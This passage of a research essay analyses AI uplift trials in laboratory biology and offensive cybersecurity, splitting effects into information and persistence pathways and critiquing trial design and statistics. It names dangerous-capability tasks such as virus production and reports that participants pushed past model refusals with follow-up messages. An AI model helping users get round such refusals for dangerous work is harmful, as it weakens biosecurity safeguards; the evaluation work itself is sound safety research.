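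| | No support | Questionnaire | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 105 | 111 | 107 |
| Felt like a two-way conversation | 1.60 | 1.97 | 5.07 |
| Felt like structured reflection | 1.85 | 4.13 | 4.45 |
| Progress after two weeks | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |

The second and third rows serve the same purpose as an isolation check. People found the chatbot much more interactive than the questionnaire but thought the two involved similar amounts of structured reflection. Progress was about a third of a standard deviation higher with the chatbot than with no support (p = 0.016). The difference in progress between the chatbot and the questionnaire was only 0.11 points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.54).

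Schimpf and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect of 0.15 points (95% interval 0.04 to 0.31) through accountability, the feeling that one will have to answer for one's progress. The estimated direct effect was −0.03. They measured accountability immediately after people set their goals, well before the outcome, which is a strength. But they did not randomise it, and their mediation model did not adjust for motivation. More motivated participants might both feel more accountable and make more progress. The trial is therefore better evidence that the chatbot increased accountability than that accountability increased progress, and the paper's title overstates the result.

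The chatbot and questionnaire arms also differed in the goals people set, not just in format. Goals set with the chatbot scored 2.04 out of 4 for specificity, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire, and 40% were unrelated to careers, compared with 11%. Schimpf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of any single feature, and recommend further trials that vary features such as turn-taking and requests for commitment. For research on uplift, their trial is mainly a test of coaching with and without conversation. It had no arm that supplied technical information, and it measured people's own ratings of progress instead of success at a fixed task.

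Dropout can bias the results of a static arm. The researchers analysed 323 of the 517 people they had randomised. Of the 84 who did not finish the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, which had to spend at least 20 minutes on the exercise. Those who stayed may have been unusually persistent. In an uplift trial, a tedious static arm could lose the people who would otherwise have given up on the task, so measured persistence in that arm would be too high. Researchers should follow everyone they randomise and count people who abandon the task as having given up.

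## What existing uplift trials show about the two pathways

None of the uplift trials discussed here gave information and coaching to separate groups, and none reports a natural direct or indirect effect. But several recorded what participants did, and the largest laboratory trial published enough counts to roughly split the effect between the two pathways.

### No clear total effect at Active Site

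The main outcome of the Active Site trial was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 novices with models had succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The table gives Hong and colleagues' results for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
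|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Every interval includes zero, though the one for cell culture nearly excludes it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 27% and 12%. Success was much rarer than planned or predicted, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. One or two lucky participants could have changed the main result, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices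 in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers.

In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful, but weak evidence about smaller effects. An estimate for either pathway would have been even less certain.

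The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In the post for METR (2026), Righetti says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. A static-answers arm would still not be cheap, because it needs its own participants. At the same average cost, the 702-person design described earlier would cost $8.7 million, although the real figure would be lower because the fixed costs would not rise with the number of participants.

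### What access changed

Participants with models began more tasks, ran fewer internet searches and got further in the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group than of the group without models completed each step except the last step of molecular cloning. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and needed a median of three attempts instead of four. As explained earlier, fewer attempts do not mean that people were less persistent.

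People with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both they and the internet group named YouTube as the most helpful resource. In molecular cloning, the model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. Access to models seems to have made people act earlier without improving their first choices.

There is less evidence that access changed how hard people worked. In the final week, effort ratings averaged 5.1 with models and 5.4 without. In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. We can work out from the published counts how success at cell culture varied with attendance.

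| | Fewer than 35 sessions | At least 35 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2 of 12 succeeded (17%) | 40 of 64 succeeded (62.5%) |
| With models | 2 of 13 succeeded (15%) | 51 of 64 succeeded (79.7%) |

This is enough to apply the mediation formula, with attendance as the mediator. In the internet group, 15.8% attended fewer than 35 sessions and 84.2% attended at least 35, so the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 0.158 × 0.154 + 0.842 × 0.797 = 0.695. The success rate was 0.553 without models and 0.688 with them, which makes the direct effect about 14 percentage points and the indirect effect about −1 point. The 95% interval for the indirect effect is roughly −8 to 7 points from sampling error alone.

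The indirect effect is close to zero because access barely changed attendance, but persistence may still have mattered. Active Site paid participants by the hour and gave them a bonus for completing the protocol, so people who had stopped trying still had a reason to come. Attendance also covers the full eight weeks, so early success or failure could have affected it, and the calculation doesn't adjust for confounders. The 14 points include any benefit from starting sooner or searching differently, so they aren't a content effect either.

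A better split would need a measure of effort in the first week or two, such as hours spent at the bench, recorded in the same way for both groups. Active Site kept laboratory notebooks and computer activity logs for everyone, so researchers might be able to construct this measure from those records.

Separating the two pathways would also require more data on participants from before assignment. Hong and colleagues measured confidence and perfectionism in the fifth session, when the model group had already had access for several days, and tested non-verbal reasoning only at the end. A reasoning score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, so non-verbal reasoning is a plausible confounder.

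The results suggest that some participants were more likely to succeed across tasks. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at cloning, we would expect about four people in the whole trial to complete the three core tasks, but nine did. Ability or diligence could explain this, and either would also affect persistence.

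The order of the tasks creates another problem. If models help people pass cell culture, they also determine who gets the chance to persist at virus production. Success at cell culture is then a treatment-induced confounder for virus production.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends dividing a task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. The pilot had only ten participants. On the first attempt, three of the five with a model succeeded, compared with one of the five without. Experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck. This help affected both the information participants had and their chance of continuing, so separating the two pathways would have required a record of each intervention.

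The pilot's report also argues that uplift studies should focus on mechanisms instead of statistical significance. Observing a few people closely can suggest which behaviours to measure, but estimating how much each mechanism contributes takes more participants than estimating the total effect.

### Why heavier users did no better

Model use at Active Site ranged from almost no tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to 1.4 million over the study. Within the model group, each additional standard deviation of use per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues conclude that people who used models more did not perform better, and that this counts against a simple dose-response relationship.

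The interval is too wide to conclude much from. For someone with a 69% chance of success, one standard deviation of extra use could be associated with a chance anywhere from 61% to 86%. The token counts also cover work on every task, while the outcome measures success on only one.

Even a precise result would not estimate the behaviour pathway, because this comparison includes only people who had access, and the pathway depends on how people's behaviour differs with and without it. Token use has the same problem as prompting when treated as a mediator, because the internet group used no tokens.

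Heavy and light users may also differ in ability. Suppose half of the people with access learn quickly and half learn slowly, and the slow learners ask the model for help more often.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Quick learners | 80% of 40 people succeed | 90% of 10 people succeed |
| Slow learners | 40% of 10 people succeed | 60% of 40 people succeed |
| Everyone | 72% succeed | 66% succeed |

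In this invented case, heavier use raises success by 10 points for quick learners and 20 points for slow ones, yet heavy users do worse overall. Diligence could instead make heavier use look more helpful than it is, if diligent people both use the model more and succeed more often for other reasons. Researchers could estimate the effect of heavier use by randomly varying how many messages people may send, although this would still not give the natural indirect effect.

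### How a small total could hide larger effects

Active Site's molecular cloning results show how opposing pathways might arise. Of the 77 people with models, 12 succeeded (15.6%), compared with 14 of the 76 without (18.4%), a difference of −2.8 points. In the model group, 60 people (78%) got as far as requesting materials.

Suppose that only 60% of the internet group had requested materials. The 60% is invented, but Hong and colleagues did find that more people with models reached this stage. Among those who requested materials, the success rate would be 20% with models and 31% without. If these rates were causal, the effect of getting more people to request materials would be (0.78 − 0.60) × 0.20, or about 3.6 percentage points. The direct effect would be 0.60 × (0.20 − 0.31), or about −6.4 points.

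In that case, the models would have got more people started but made them less likely to succeed afterwards. A developer who saw only the total of −2.8 points might conclude that access made little difference. If the next model gave better advice and still got more people started, uplift could rise quickly.

The same could be true of the main outcome, which had a total effect of −1.4 points, but we cannot determine this from Active Site's data.

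### Bad advice or lack of hands-on skill

Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked more closely at why people with models failed at cloning. They began with the choice of DNA fragments, which people make entirely on a computer. They expected models to be particularly useful here because this step requires no manual skill.

| Stage reached in the model group | Original coding | Reanalysis |
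|---|---|---|
| Received access | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the correct fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | Not coded | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The original coding counted a request as correct if it included the right fragments, even when the person had also asked for several others. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked laboratory notebooks to see which fragments each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and another four the wrong method.

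Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 did not succeed. The original coding implied that 44 of the 48 failed in the laboratory after making the right choice. According to the reanalysis, only 17 did, and the other 31 went into their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked. This shifts the explanation for most of the failures from poor hands-on skill towards the models' wrong advice.

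Some of those 31 people may have contributed to the mistake by leaving out information the model needed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and made several serious mistakes that the newer models don't make. They suggest that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but we can't tell from better answers alone how much more often novices would succeed.

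If a newer model gives good advice even when the question is poor, users' prompting skill should matter less. That would probably enlarge the content pathway. It could also enlarge the behaviour pathway, because people who get useful answers have more reason to continue.

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Those 12 are 21% of the 56 people in the original coding. Neither figure is the effect of having the right plan. The 29 were not a random sample, and whatever helped them choose correctly, such as ability or care, may also have helped them at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the laboratory even with the right plan, and say the success rate could be as high as 41%.

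Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan. If the 31 who actually received none had succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, there would have been about 25 successes. The success rate could have been anywhere from 20% (12 successes, if all 31 had still failed) to 72% (43 successes, if all 31 had succeeded).

To find out how access affected the quality of people's plans, researchers would need the same coding for the internet group. We know that 14 of its 76 members succeeded, but the meaning of that result depends on how many had a workable plan:

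- If 35 had one, 40% of them succeeded, about the same as in the model group. Models would have lowered the number of people with a workable plan, and this would explain the whole deficit.
- If 20 had one, 70% of them succeeded. Models would have helped people make plans but left those with a workable plan less likely to succeed in the laboratory.

Both cases give the same total effect. The notebooks could show which is closer to the truth. Researchers could also use them to fit the reversed specification described earlier, with the quality of the plan as the mediator. They should code each person's first attempt instead of the last, so that the mediator comes before most of the laboratory work. They would still need to account for differences in ability.

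### Models that outperform their users

Computer-based tasks don't require manual skill, and trials that use them have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across eight sets of biology tasks. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.5.

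Average scores on four of the task sets show how these novices compared with models working alone and with experts.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
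| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – |

(A dash marks a score not included in this comparison.)

On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored almost twice as high as novices who could consult models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices with models scored higher than the model alone, although a few participants had found the exam's questions online.

The gap between how well users perform with a model and how well the model performs alone shows that useful content was available to people who failed to benefit from it. The gap doesn't measure the behaviour pathway, which depends on how users behave with access compared with how they behave without it. Novices could make poor use of a model and still gain from the persistence it encourages.

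One long virology exercise offers weak evidence about the content pathway. Both groups received the key scientific paper, which made the exercise more like a comparison between static information and static information plus a model. The internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This result fits the idea that much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding information. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single exercise whose instructions accidentally omitted a required section.

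The researchers also used language models, blinded to group assignment, to classify participants' responses. Access did not significantly affect signs of independent research, but it increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, with a wide interval from 6 to 67. The study therefore suggests that error correction may explain the improvement better than information gathering does.

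This shows that access changed error correction, but not that the additional corrections raised people's scores, which is also needed to show that error correction is a mediator. Correcting an error is also hard to separate from receiving better information, since the model may have supplied the correction.

In the study, people who deferred more to models tended to score higher, and 83% of those with model access tried to verify the answers. At Active Site, where the advice was often wrong, deferring to it could have hurt performance. An estimate from one model and task may therefore not apply to another.

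Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without models on successive tasks. This shows how each person behaved without a model on other questions, which comes closer to observing M(0) than comparing different people does. Participants also recorded their best answer and confidence every 30 minutes, and could stop early if they had made no progress. To split the effect, researchers could measure persistence by the time each person worked, if they had that time for every question in both conditions. They would also need to check whether experience with models changed how people worked on later questions without them. With only ten people, this analysis would be a pilot at most.

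### From chatbots to agents in cyber trials

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with access to AI, attempted three series of cybersecurity challenges. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but none were expert attackers.

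The researchers found mostly insignificant uplift in completing a whole series, and almost nobody completed the harder series with or without AI. On the easiest series, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. This fits a pattern in which AI helps the least skilled most, though the evidence is limited.

Novices gained most on the first questions of a series. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Basic skills would belong largely to the content pathway and motivation to the behaviour pathway, so onboarding uplift combines the two effects that a mediation analysis would try to separate.

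To separate the two pathways, researchers would need to know when each person in both groups stopped making a serious effort and, after the first question, how likely each person thought they were to succeed. They could also give some members of the internet group the solution to that question. If these people then got as far as the AI group, AI's advantage would lie mainly in getting people past the first question. They might continue because of what they learned from the solution or because it encouraged them, so researchers would still need to measure motivation.

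Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant. The comparisons also include only participants who finished, so if AI enables slower participants to finish, the average time among finishers could stay the same even if AI makes everyone faster.

Half of the people with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Refusals can act through both pathways, so separating the two would also require logs of when refusals occurred and what people did next.

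A companion study suggests that such results can become outdated quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants, who had eight hours and 2025 chatbots, almost never completed the harder challenges.

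The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in mainly when a process stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but no new novices took part. The researchers may have noticed problems that a novice would miss, and a novice might have given up before the agent was working. In at least one case, a model also built on another model's progress, so the runs did not all start from the same point.

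Sperisen and colleagues tested what an agent can do, so their study has no human behaviour to use as a mediator. A new trial could randomly assign novices to a chatbot, an agent or the internet alone, and record the novices' instructions separately from the agent's actions. Adding a fourth group, with an agent limited to a few attempts, would show how much of the uplift depended on automated retrying.

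### Developers' own trials

AI developers also run uplift trials before releasing models, but most of the published ones are small. Earlier trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants, according to the study of computer-based biology tasks. The study also reports that Anthropic's trials with novices found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The later planning trial for Mythos Preview had 12 people in its model group, whereas even the invented trial would need 54 per group to detect its total effect.

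A written plan is at least easier to analyse than eight weeks of laboratory work. Developers could record how long people in both groups worked, when they began writing and which sources they used, and could ask experts to grade an early draft. Fixed sessions like those in Amazon's study would limit what developers could learn about persistence from these records.

Small trials could become more informative if a developer repeated the same task with each new model. The internet group's behaviour does not depend on which model is being tested, so researchers could pool these groups across trials to estimate M(0) more precisely. They would have to recruit similar people each time and check that ordinary internet search had not improved between trials. The groups with models would be harder to pool because each would have used a different model.

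Some recent evaluations involve no users. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three biology tests for its November 2026 model. The tests measure whether the model can predict the results of experiments, invent methods in computational biology, and carry out laboratory work in a simulation. Such tests may reveal a dangerous capability sooner than slower trials would. They cannot show whether access would make a person start a project or persist with it, so a developer would still have to recruit people to estimate the behaviour pathway.
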